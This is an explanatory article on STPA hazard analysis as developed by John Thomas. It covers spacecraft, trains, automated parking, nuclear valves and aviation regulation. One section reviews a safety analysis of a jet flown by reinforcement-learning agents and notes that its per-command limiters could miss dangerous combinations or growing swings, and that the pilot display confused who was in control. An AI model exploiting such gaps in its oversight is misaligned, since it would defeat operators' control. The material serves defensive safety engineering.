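# John P. Thomas on STPA hazard analysis for automated and AI-enabled systems

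## John Thomas and how STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out, preferably before building a system, how it could cause deaths, injuries or other outcomes its stakeholders will not accept. Older methods mostly cover accidents caused by parts breaking. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact in a harmful way. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, created the method and the theory of accidents behind it. John P. Thomas, who wrote his doctorate under her, formalized several of its steps, and engineers now learn them in that form.

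According to MIT's web page *Dr. John P. Thomas*, Thomas held engineering jobs in aerospace, cars, defence and telecoms, noticed the same problems recurring in large systems, and returned to university to study them. He received his doctorate in 2013. He now directs MIT's Engineering Systems Laboratory, is executive director of the Partnership for Systems Approaches to Safety and Security, and sits on committees that write safety standards for aircraft and road vehicles. His more recent work deals with automation that induces human error, for instance through mode confusion, in which an operator is mistaken about what the automation is doing. In the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), Leveson wrote the opening chapter on theory and Thomas wrote the chapter on how to carry out an analysis.

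### An accident in which nothing broke

In his tutorial slides *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) explains the theory with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. During its descent the spacecraft unfolded its legs, as planned. This shook the footpads, and the sensors there picked up the vibration, which was within their design specification. They sent the computer a momentary touchdown signal, as required, and the computer shut down the descent engines, as specified. The lander was still in the air and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

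In the handbook, Leveson puts the height at 40 metres. She writes that false signals from the legs were expected, but the software requirements did not mention them, perhaps because nobody meant the software to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

Whether it is fair to say "nothing failed" depends on what counts as a failure. In his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) uses the word for a component that does not meet its own requirements. Requirements that overlook leg vibration are themselves defective, but an analyst who asks how each component might break has no place to record that defect.

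Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), allows for it by treating safety as a problem of control. Its basic unit is a feedback loop in which a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a process model, meaning whatever it takes to be true of the process, and a control algorithm that uses that model to choose actions. Thomas uses the word "beliefs" here for both software and people, though a person's process model is usually called a mental model. He takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: a goal, the power to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. The lander's computer had a goal and the power to act, but it had no reliable way to observe touchdown, so its model wrongly indicated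 that the craft was on the ground.

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and contains no procedure. STPA is the procedure for finding inadequate control in a design. A related method, CAST, is used to find inadequate control in accidents that have already occurred.

### The four steps

The first step of an analysis is to define its purpose. Stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent, which can include deaths, a failed mission or a data leak. Engineers then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions outside it. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers control only the hazards. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind direction, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city, but they can do something about a release of radioactive material, so the release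 is the hazard. Similarly, "aircraft violate minimum separation" is a hazard. "Brake failure" is not, because it names a cause inside one component, and neither is "aircraft in flight", because nobody wants to prevent that state. Seven to ten hazards are usually enough, and engineers invert each one to get a constraint that the system must satisfy.

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and their feedback. Controllers with more authority sit higher on the page, so air traffic control is above the flight crew, the crew is above the aircraft's automation, and the automation is above the physical aircraft. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that the recipient will obey or that the feedback will be accurate. Drawing the diagram can itself reveal problems, such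 as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component. It also shows what information each controller needs. For example, a brake controller that has to pulse the brakes in a skid needs wheel speeds to detect the skid.

The third step goes through the commands and looks for unsafe control actions, commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types:

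1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
2. The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops a continuous command too soon or keeps it up too long.

A correctly written unsafe control action has five parts. In one of the handbook's examples, the automatic brake controller (the source) provides (the type) the brake command (the control action) during a normal takeoff (the context), and a reference at the end links the entry to a hazard. The context matters most. Engineers would never build in a command that was unsafe in every situation, so the team must specify when it is unsafe. The context must also describe actual conditions. "When the controller wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is a mistake here because a false belief is a cause, which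 belongs in the next step. The team also may not remove an entry because a backup system exists or because the event looks unlikely, since STPA is a worst-case method and assigns no probabilities.

The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which describe why a controller might issue an unsafe control action or how a safe command might fail to take effect.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". Their chapter does not include the proof, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A controller either gives a command or does not, and if it does, the command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. This completeness applies only to the types, so analysts can still miss contexts, which were the main focus of Thomas's thesis.

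### Unsafe commands as logic

Before the thesis, analysts had little guidance beyond the list of types. Thomas criticizes the results as ad hoc and often vague. For example, an engineer can do little with "Space station robotic arm captures space vehicle too early", but can turn "captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on" directly into a requirement.

His remedy is to write every hazardous control action (the thesis's term for an unsafe control action) as four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co). SC is the source controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and Co is the context. The type is either Provided or Not Provided, and timing is expressed through extra columns or through the context. The context is a combination of conditions, each pairing one variable with one value, such as "train motion: stopped".

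The variables come from the hazards. In Thomas's example of a proton therapy machine, the hazard is irradiating the wrong part of a patient. Two variables follow directly from it, the area about to be irradiated and the areas that must not be. The first depends on the beam's target and the patient's position, which in turn depends on the position of the table, and so on. A controller's process model must contain at least every variable that appears in a hazardous context.

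Given the controllers, commands, variables and values, a program can list every possible combination. It usually cannot identify which combinations cause a hazard, because early in a project there is no detailed model of the system to test them against, so engineers do this instead. Thomas describes their work as trimming, because the list already contains every hazardous action and they only have to delete the harmless ones. The list is complete only for the variables that someone thought to include, and he concedes that the method still relies on the analyst to find them.

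The engineers' verdicts fill in two functions. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true when providing the command in that context causes hazard H. HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true when not providing it does. A third function, R(SC, CA, Co), is true when the controller is required to give the command. The safety requirements then follow from two rules:

- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co): if giving the command is hazardous, the controller must not give it.
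- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co): if withholding it is hazardous, the controller must give it.

Software can search the contexts for an R that obeys both, and print the result in a formal requirements language.

### The train doors

Thomas's running example is a controller for train doors, with three hazards: doors that close on a person, doors that open when the train is moving or not in a station, and people who cannot get out in an emergency. Take the command to open the doors. Four variables matter, each with two values: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 contexts. Many of them collapse, because once the train is moving, for instance, the other three variables make no difference to the verdict. Combining Thomas's separate tables for giving and withholding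 the command yields this:

| Train | Emergency | At platform | Person in doorway | Contexts | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | 8 | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Only if late | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Either | 2 | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | 1 | No | No |

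So the rules forbid opening the doors in ten contexts and require it in five. The remaining context is an ordinary station stop, where the train has stopped at a platform, there is no emergency and the doorway is clear. Keeping the doors shut there would not lead to any of the three hazards. Thomas therefore adds another function, FP, for commands the system needs to do its job, and a rule that FP also implies R, so that the doors open for passengers.

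The logic also exposes conflicts. If HP and HNP are both true of the same command in the same context, no R can satisfy both rules, and the controller has no safe option. If HP and FP are both true, the system cannot do its job without causing a hazard. A program can find both kinds of conflict by searching the tables, but people still have to resolve them, generally by changing the design.

The search depends on what engineers write down, so it cannot detect a conflict they resolve in their heads before filling in the table. For example, if there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors risks a fall, but keeping them shut traps the passengers. Thomas calls this a conflict in a footnote, but his table for withholding the open command marks closed doors on a moving train as safe in all circumstances, so the search would miss it. Presumably he had already assumed his own solution, which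 is to let passengers escape into the next carriage while the train brakes.

The check found more in a nuclear example from the same thesis, about the command to close a valve on the main steam line. Four variables again gave sixteen contexts. In seven of them, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. All seven involved a rupture or leak while the backup cooling was inadequate. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses might not have examined those seven contexts for this valve. His provisional answers for them, which he wanted domain experts to review, differed from how existing valve controllers behaved.

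Sixteen contexts are manageable, but ten two-valued variables would give 1,024. Thomas keeps the number down mainly by abstraction. He uses "emergency" for anything that requires evacuation and records speed only as stopped or moving. The values must still cover every possibility. For example, "open" and "closed" leave out a door that is partly open. For bigger tables, engineers can write general rules and have software apply them to each row. Thomas reports filling tables of several hundred rows from a handful of rules.

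### Explaining an unsafe command

To find out why a brake controller might stay idle on landing, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst start from that unsafe control action and work backwards. They give four reasons why a controller might behave unsafely. It may physically fail. Its control algorithm may be flawed, or may have become inadequate as conditions changed. It may receive an unsafe command from another controller. Or its process model may not match reality, in which case the analyst must also ask what was wrong with the feedback.

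In one of their scenarios, the automatic brakes do not engage after touchdown because the controller has received no touchdown indication and its process model still has the aircraft in the air. A failed sensor could cause this, but it could also happen without a breakdown if the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and turn too slowly, a filter delays the wheel-speed signal, or a crosswind landing produces conflicting air and ground indications.

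The analyst must also consider how a safe command might not have its intended effect. On the control path, a wiring error may stop the brake command from reaching the actuator. In the controlled process, the brakes may engage but the aircraft may keep sliding. For security, the analyst also asks how an adversary could cause each of these problems. Leveson and Thomas warn against simply listing causes such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", because a list hides how several factors combine.

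All this is sensible guidance, but it is much looser than the rules for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, reproduces the complaint that "the scenario process feels ad-hoc". Beginners got stuck. Scenarios had no standard wording and repeated one another, reviewers had no good way to spot a missing one, and working backwards from each unsafe command became laborious in complex systems. His newer, formal method works from the top down instead. It starts from four broad classes of scenario, and each class locates the trouble in a different part of the control loop. For an unsafe command that a controller gives, they look like this:

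| Class | Pattern | On the lander |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The feedback shows the true state, and the controller gives the unsafe command anyway | The touchdown input shows a lander in the air, and the computer cuts the thrusters |
| Unsafe feedback | The feedback does not show the true state | The lander is in the air, and the touchdown input does not show it |
| Unsafe control execution | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The computer sends no cut-off command, but one reaches the thrusters |
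| Unsafe process behaviour | The process does not receive the command, but acts as if it had | The thrusters stop without any command |

Each of the four types of unsafe control action has its own version of the four patterns, so there are sixteen templates. The analyst fills in the blanks from the unsafe control action and looks for broad solutions before going into detail. The team then refines the scenario, with and without component failures, and looks for more specific solutions. Refining can be as simple as asking people who know the system, which took under 15 minutes in one real project. Where a project needs more rigour, the analyst goes through a generic model of a controller and checks its responsibilities, algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs, internal modes and any other inputs that might override the correct one.

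For the lander, the first pattern is that the computer cuts the thrusters even though its input correctly shows the craft in the air. Considering this case, however implausible it seems, produces a requirement that the software must not allow a cut-off without an active landing indication. According to Thomas, the real software lacked that requirement, and this contributed to the crash.

The unsafe-feedback pattern leads the analyst to the vibration. If a working sensor reports touchdown, the vibration at the footpad must have exceeded its threshold. The analyst can then ask the engineers what could shake the footpads that hard while the lander is still in the air. Unfolding the legs could, and so could opening the parachute. The team might then filter out very brief signals, ignore the sensors until late in the descent, or detect touchdown by some means other than vibration. Thomas already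 knew the answer when he wrote the example, so it illustrates the reasoning but cannot show that an analyst at the time would have found the flaw.

Thomas points out that the handbook already contained the four classes, under its headings for controllers, feedback, control paths and controlled processes. He added standard wording, an order of work and a way to check coverage. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) describes eight years of trials and lists fourteen, including work with the Japanese space agency, the US Army, Qualcomm and Google. He writes that in every one, the new process found scenarios that people had previously overlooked. However, he gives no counts and does not compare similar teams using the old and new guidance on the same system, and many of the trials are his own projects or MIT theses. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the templates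 rather than from a second look by people who knew the method well. Thomas acknowledges that the new process has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he does not yet know whether it takes longer to carry out.

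## Automated parking and a drone flown by neural networks

Unsafe commands are hardest to explain when the controller is a person. An engineer can read a brake controller's code, but to explain why a driver did not brake, the engineer has to work out what the driver believed at that moment. Megan France, then a master's student at MIT, and Thomas developed an extension of STPA to help with this. According to France, in *Engineering for humans* (2017), analysts using STPA were already asked to look for the conditions behind an "error", but had little guidance on why people behave as they do. With the extension, they look for reasons why an unsafe action could have seemed right to the person who took it. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) tries the extension on the pilots of Air France 447, an airliner that stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009. France's master's thesis,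 which Leveson advised, applies it to cars.

### How a driver comes to act unsafely

The extension divides a human controller into three parts. One is the mental model, which holds beliefs about the state of the automation (is the parking system on?), its behaviour (will it brake for an obstacle?) and the surroundings (is anything in the way?). Another part updates those beliefs from what the person sees, hears and remembers, and the other chooses an action.

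Mode confusion, in these terms, is a false belief about the automation's state or behaviour. In an appendix to their handbook, Leveson and Thomas distinguish several kinds of mode that a person can get wrong, including the automation's operating mode, the mode of its display, and the "supervisory mode" (who or what is in charge of the automation). On Air France 447, the autopilot switched itself off when ice blocked a speed probe, and the flight control system kept running in a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall.

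The appendix also describes how such beliefs go wrong. People who give a command tend to assume that the automation has carried it out, and update their mental model without noticing. A driver who sees the steering wheel turn by itself may conclude that the automation is steering. Automation that behaves one way with a few exceptions is especially confusing. Leveson and Thomas advise bringing in a human factors expert for this part of the analysis, and they warn that their list of causes is far from complete.

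### From a false belief to a design change

France and Thomas analyzed an automated parking system with engineers from General Motors. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) follows one unsafe control action, in which the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer does not react to an obstacle. To brake in time, the driver has to know whether the system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether there is an obstacle on a collision path. The driver can be wrong about any of these, for example by seeing the obstacle without realizing that the car will hit it. A driver who is unsure is better off than one who is wrong, because doubt may lead them to check.

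Suppose the driver thinks the parking system is on when it is off. The analyst then asks how that belief arose. For example, the system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed a change without understanding it.

The team considered why a driver might fail to brake despite knowing that the system is on, that it has not reacted and that something is in the way. The driver may not know that the brake pedal still works during automatic parking, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to act.

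Green and colleagues write that the extension can help suggest solutions as well as problems, but they stop at the causes. Those causes call for different remedies, which the single label "driver error" would not have suggested. If the driver missed the switch-off, the car could sound a warning and hold its brakes until the driver takes over. If the driver heard a warning but misunderstood it, a louder one would achieve little, and the car would have to state plainly that the driver must now brake. A driver who does not know that the pedal works needs a different remedy.

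A designer can also make the false belief less dangerous. Thomas (2018) gives the example of a gear shifter that misled drivers even though nothing in it had broken. The shifter was monostable, meaning it sprang back to the same position after each gear change, so its position did not show which gear the car was in. He contrasts it with a rival design that sets the parking brake automatically, which makes the car much less likely to roll away if a driver gets out wrongly believing it is in park.

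### More automation, more unsafe actions

The General Motors study also compared four versions of the parking system, using SAE's levels of driving automation. The team split Level 2 into two designs, a and b.

| Level | What the car does | Unsafe actions, driver | Unsafe actions, computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| 2a | Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| 2b | Also accelerates and changes gear | 38 | 28 | 66 |
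| 3 | Also detects and responds to obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The computer's list of unsafe actions grows as it gains commands. The driver's list hardly shrinks, and it is longest at Level 3, where the car does the most. Moving from Level 2b to Level 3 gives the computer the job of watching for obstacles, which leaves 32 of the driver's unsafe actions in place, removes six and adds twelve.

These counts do not measure risk, because STPA assigns no probabilities and an analyst can split one entry into two by wording it more narrowly. They are still evidence that automating a task does not simply remove the driver's mistakes. At Levels 2a and 2b, the car brakes automatically during the manoeuvre, but the driver is still responsible for avoiding obstacles. A driver who has watched the car brake several times could easily assume that it will also brake for a child.

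Thomas later advised Cabosky's (2020) thesis, *Application of hierarchy to STPA*, which analysed a Level 2 traffic assistant for highways proposed by the driving-software company Zenuity. She examined it at three levels of detail, refining the control structure, unsafe control actions and scenarios each time, and focused on interactions between the driver and the feature. She reports significant insights into the design at every level, including the coarsest. If that holds generally, carmakers can begin the analysis before the design is complete, when changes cost little. But this is one thesis on one feature, and other teams may not find the coarse analysis as productive.

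At the University of Stuttgart, Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, used the extension to tabulate the false beliefs a safety pilot might hold, and derived recommendations for design and training. The main objection to the extension concerns its use for cars. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) argues that it puts the human at the top of the control structure, which suits an operator supervising a plant but not a driver who shares the low-level work of driving with a computer. Level 1 parking is such a case, since the computer steers while the driver brakes and changes gear. Leveson and Thomas do allow for a person who bypasses the automation and acts on the process directly. That answers part of the objection, but the analyst must still work out how two controllers share one task.

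### Where STPA fits in car safety standards

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*), does not cover the case of a driver misled by a parking system that works as specified. It addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and expressly excludes their nominal performance. The 2018 edition is still in force. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of the next edition.

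ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It addresses hazards caused by gaps in the specification or by inadequate system performance, and it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO published the first edition in 2022 and began work on a draft revision in July 2026.

An appendix to ISO 21448 lists STPA as one suitable method, but STPA does not fully match the standard's requirements. In *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (2025), Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues give the example of a car that drives over a snow-covered kerb beside a bus stop. ISO 21448 requires engineers to identify both the triggering condition (the snow) and the weakness it exposes (poor perception of lanes). STPA treats both as causal factors and has no systematic way to list the road conditions that might matter. The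 context tables in Thomas's thesis have the same gap. Ahlbrecht and colleagues therefore add separate steps for specifying the car's intended behaviour and finding hazardous departures from it.

SAE International, the engineering body that also defines the automation levels, publishes guidance on STPA. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (J3187), first published in 2022, initially dealt with cars. A revision in May 2023 extended the guidance to every industry. That September, SAE added two appendices, one on how people and machines interact and one on using STPA for the subject matter of ISO 21448. A later SAE document, J3307, sets a standard for STPA evaluations.

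MIT names Thomas as a member of the committees responsible for ISO 26262 and J3187, but mentions ISO 21448 only in a list of standards in his technical background. Committee membership does not show which passages he wrote, and there is no sign that he helped write ISO 21448.

### A landing aborted on low fuel

Software can also act on incorrect information about its surroundings. Bowers and Thomas explain this in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (2024), using an example Thomas drew up in 2021. The example is based on the X-47B, an unmanned jet that the US Navy tested on aircraft carriers. An automatic controller flies the aircraft, and a remote operator supervises. The unsafe control action is the controller aborting a landing when fuel is too low.

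The controller has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it relies on the aircraft's sideslip (its sideways motion through the air), measured higher up. The software treats high sideslip as a sign of strong crosswind below, and its rule is to abort immediately if the crosswind is too strong. In the illustration, the wind on the ground is acceptable, so the process model is wrong even though no sensor has failed. The rule also triggers before the aircraft is low enough for a better measurement, and it gives crosswind priority over low fuel.

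The second unsafe control action is that the remote operator does not give the command that forces the aircraft to land, which could still save it. The operator knows that fuel is low and has a report that the crosswind on the ground is fine. The controller's feedback doesn't mention crosswind, and the controller confirmed the landing without taking crosswind into account, so the operator expects a normal landing. The abort comes without warning, and the operator may request the landing again, which leads to another abort and uses more fuel.

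The operator judges the wind correctly but is wrong about the software, so better training on crosswinds would not help. Thomas traces the problem to the abort rule, gaps in the operator's procedures, and the missing wind measurement, which the designers had considered redundant. An analysis that stopped at the first unsafe control action would have found the bad rule but missed why the human backup might not work.

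### Neural networks at the controls

The illustration relies on a rule that an analyst can read, but a neural network has no such rule written down, and Bowers and Thomas had to analyse an aircraft flown by several neural networks. Ryan Bowers was a flight test engineer with the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron. On 25 July 2023, AI agents flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an unmanned jet, during a three-hour flight at Eglin in Florida. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2023) called it the first flight of its machine-learning algorithms on that aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* reports that the algorithms had matured over millions of hours of simulation and in flights on another test aircraft, the X-62 VISTA.

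The developers used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each agent received data about the aircraft, its safety limits and other objects, and issued commands for roll rate, throttle and vertical acceleration (how hard to pull up or push down). Completely separate programmes had built the aircraft and the agents, so the test team had to make the combination safe.

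The team had three layers of protection:

- **The aircraft.** Its flight computer clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range and cut the agent off if the aircraft exceeded limits on speed or altitude.
- **The agent.** Its developers had trained it in simulation to stay within limits, and it was to disable itself if it exceeded them.
- **The test procedures.** A remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to do so if the aircraft broke any limit. The team also held briefings on unsafe behaviour to expect.

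Bowers and Thomas's most important choice was to treat the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and ask whether the protections around it could handle every situation. In the last step of STPA, analysts normally ask why a controller would give an unsafe command. Nobody could answer that reliably for this network, and with the black-box approach the team did not have to. The AI's possible actions were also limited, because it could reach the control surfaces only through the flight computer, using a handful of commands. The team could therefore examine that channel thoroughly.

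The work took three sessions. The first lasted four days, combined training with analysis, and covered only the aircraft. The second lasted five days, also included training, and added the AI to the analysis. The third lasted two days and covered the AI in more detail.

### What the analysis found

The first finding concerned the command limiters, which checked each command separately and so could not block a dangerous combination of individually acceptable commands. A hard pull and a fast roll, for example, can together put more strain on an airframe than either does alone. The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so an agent could alternate left and right in growing swings, each within limits, until the aircraft was out of control. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres as well as unsafe individual values.

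A more practical flaw in the automatic cut-off was that the team could not easily change its speed and altitude limits, so they could only test it by flying the aircraft to the real limits. With adjustable limits, testers could set an artificial floor high above the ground and check that the cut-off worked when the aircraft dropped through it. Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable and involving testers early enough in the design to ask for this.

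The last of the three findings was that the remote pilot's display could cause mode confusion. It showed whether "autonomy mode" was on or off, but the agent was not always flying when the mode was on. The pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. A pilot who wrongly believes the agent is in control may leave the aircraft with nobody flying it, and one who wrongly believes the agent is not in control may be surprised by its next command. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

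Their earlier conference paper described the danger more strongly. Its abstract, which appears in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, refers to "potentially catastrophic scenarios" caused by confusion over who was in control. It also reports a fourth finding, that a safety feature introduced new risks. The feature was a scripted manoeuvre that levelled the aircraft's wings and nose and steadied its speed after the agent gave up control and before the pilot took over.

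The timing makes these findings more persuasive. The team applied STPA after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments and before the flight tests, so it was looking for problems that the earlier work had missed. However, any further review of that length by people who knew the aircraft might have found some of the same problems. Bowers and Thomas do not compare their results with such a review, and Thomas was assessing a method he had helped to create. The successful flight in July adds little evidence, because one safe flight cannot show whether the extra precautions were necessary.

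The team also started too late to use everything it found. The aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team addressed some problems with what Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids", mostly extra test procedures. They describe these as heavy-handed and recommend using STPA during design. They also advise setting aside at least five days for a detailed analysis, preferably in person, and bringing in operators, system specialists and, if possible, STPA experts.

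Because the study treated the network as a black box and covered only flight test operations, it also could not show which unsafe commands the agent was likely to give or how to train it to give fewer. An earlier paper, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), applied STPA to an unmanned wingman in which a neural network flew in formation while a separate system prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a permitted area. That analysis included the wingman's internal elements along with the ground station and the crewed lead aircraft. It aimed to work out the safety constraints such a system should enforce, whereas the XQ-58A team had to take its protective system largely as it was.

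## STPA against older methods in nuclear power and aviation

Nobody tried another method in the XQ-58A study, so it does not show whether one would have found the same problems. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have compared STPA with the methods they already used, mainly fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA).

A fault tree starts from the event to prevent, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and works down to the combinations of smaller mishaps that could cause it. In an FMEA, the analyst instead supposes that one component has failed and follows the effects upwards. This takes a lot of work. Ray Torok of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, told advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that an FMEA might fill 1,000 pages and cover many failures with no bearing on safety (NRC transcript, *Advisory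 Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). FMEA worksheets also usually cover failures one at a time, so they can miss dangerous pairs that a fault tree would show.

Thomas objects that both methods start from failures. As Thomas describes the accident model behind fault trees, an event is a departure from specified behaviour that either happens or does not, and its effects run in one direction. The model has no way to represent feedback loops or an operator's beliefs. An analyst of the Mars Polar Lander could have entered "touchdown sensor fails" in a fault tree, but the sensor worked.

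An analyst can write "computer mistakes leg vibration for touchdown" in a box on a fault tree, but they would have to think of it first, and a list of broken parts wouldn't suggest it. So the objection is about what each method prompts people to look for, and only trials can show how much difference that makes.

### Steam valves and coolant pumps

Thomas's study for the NRC concerned the main steam isolation valve in the evolutionary power reactor design. His thesis had found seven contexts in which no command to this valve was safe. *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* explains why. The valve normally stays open and closes if a steam generator tube, a feedwater pipe or the steam line ruptures. Leaving it open after a rupture can spread contaminated coolant or cool the reactor too quickly. Closing it restricts heat removal, so other systems have to take over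 the cooling. If they cannot, closing the valve cuts off the only cooling that still works. Thomas suggests that it may then be best to leave the valve open for limited cooling until the operators find a solution.

That is a useful question to ask a reactor designer, but Thomas used only STPA, so the study does not show that a fault tree would have missed the conflict.

An EPRI team compared six methods: two kinds of FMEA, fault trees, STPA, purpose graph analysis and HAZOP, in which a group applies guide words such as "no" or "more" to each part of a design. Bruce Geddes, a team member, told the NRC's advisers that the team had applied every method to two real plant events from its earlier research. Dave Blanchard explained the fault trees. Thomas attended as a member of the team and presumably handled STPA.

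The first event involved high-pressure coolant injection, an emergency system in which a steam turbine drives a pump that forces water into the reactor. When the water level falls, a valve opens to admit steam. A switch on that valve then enables a digital controller, which adjusts a second valve, the governor valve, to reach the required flow. No component failed. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, calls the exercise a "blind test" and says that STPA identified the problem. The unsafe control action was opening the governor valve further when the turbine was already too fast. One cause he lists is an enabling signal that arrives late because the switch's setpoint is too high. His chart of the real event marks that signal at 17%, apparently of the steam valve's travel, which is consistent with that cause.

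It is a good match, but a late signal is one of fourteen causes on that slide. Several others are ordinary sensor or communication faults, and the late signal is not ranked above them. It is also unclear who was blind to the real incidents. In a later summary of what appears to be the same test, Thomas writes that expert teams applied the methods independently, that none of them knew about the incidents, and that only STPA found the critical flaws. But Geddes and his colleagues had already researched the events they chose, so the comparison was probably not blind for everyone, though whoever applied STPA may still have been unaware of the outcome.

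The older methods did well on the second event, which occurred in a plant's circulating water system. Blanchard's fault tree showed that losing certain pairs of control components could stop the plant despite its redundant pumps. HAZOP then showed how one fault could disable both communication modules in a cabinet. In the real event, a technician replacing one module dropped a screw that shorted out the other. Engineers with some 30 years' experience had missed this possibility in their FMEA. Because the cause was a hardware failure, the result does not contradict Thomas's objection, but it is a reason to keep using fault trees and HAZOP.

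The nuclear industry kept the older methods. EPRI concluded that no single method was enough for digital systems, and Sandia National Laboratories developed HAZCADS, a combined process that uses STPA to find unsafe control actions and then adds them to a fault tree.

The NRC has been slower. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes seminars and workshops attended by 59 staff members. Thomas reports that they learned the concepts and found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The staff considered STPA a suitable complement to existing reviews. They were more wary of a licence application that relied on STPA in place of diverse backup designs, because they had no criteria for judging such an analysis or the people who performed it. Gutierrez and Cook, two NRC researchers, later presented lessons from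 a trial application in *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (2024), which gives their own views and not the agency's.

### The FAA evaluation

Aviation regulators have given STPA its most favourable official reception. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The project involved about 20 FAA specialists and experts from the European regulator EASA, Brazil's regulator ANAC, the UN aviation body ICAO, and NASA. Most had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

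Some early participants first wrote down the questions an evaluation should answer. The group then learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed the standard safety process. Another team gathered records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service. The participants saw these records only after finishing their analyses. They then answered the original questions.

vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, describe one of the systems, which shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust on the ground. Shutting an engine down in flight would be dangerous, so the analyst asks what could make the software treat a flying aircraft as one on the ground with a stuck engine. They report three catastrophic design flaws. One involved no failure at all: in certain conditions, moving the thrust levers faster than usual would shut down both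 engines. Similar systems had in fact shut down both engines in 2016 and 2018. After the 2018 event the aircraft landed but the crew could not restart the engines, and maintenance staff could find no failed component. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched the STPA findings.

This is stronger evidence than an opinion survey. But an engineer at Rolls-Royce had applied STPA to a system of this kind by 2014, and Thomas had used both shutdowns in a 2023 talk on the evidence for STPA. Even if the participants didn't know about the shutdowns, their instructor probably did, and he had reason to expect this system to show the method at its best. A harder test would include systems with clean service records, to see how many alarming scenarios STPA produces for them.

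The survey results were lopsided. Every participant said that STPA was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about software and about people. On some broader questions there was less agreement:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would STPA catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Does STPA offer more than current practice for technologies such as autonomy? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
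| Should safety assessments incorporate STPA? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Will they? | 75% | 12% | 13% |

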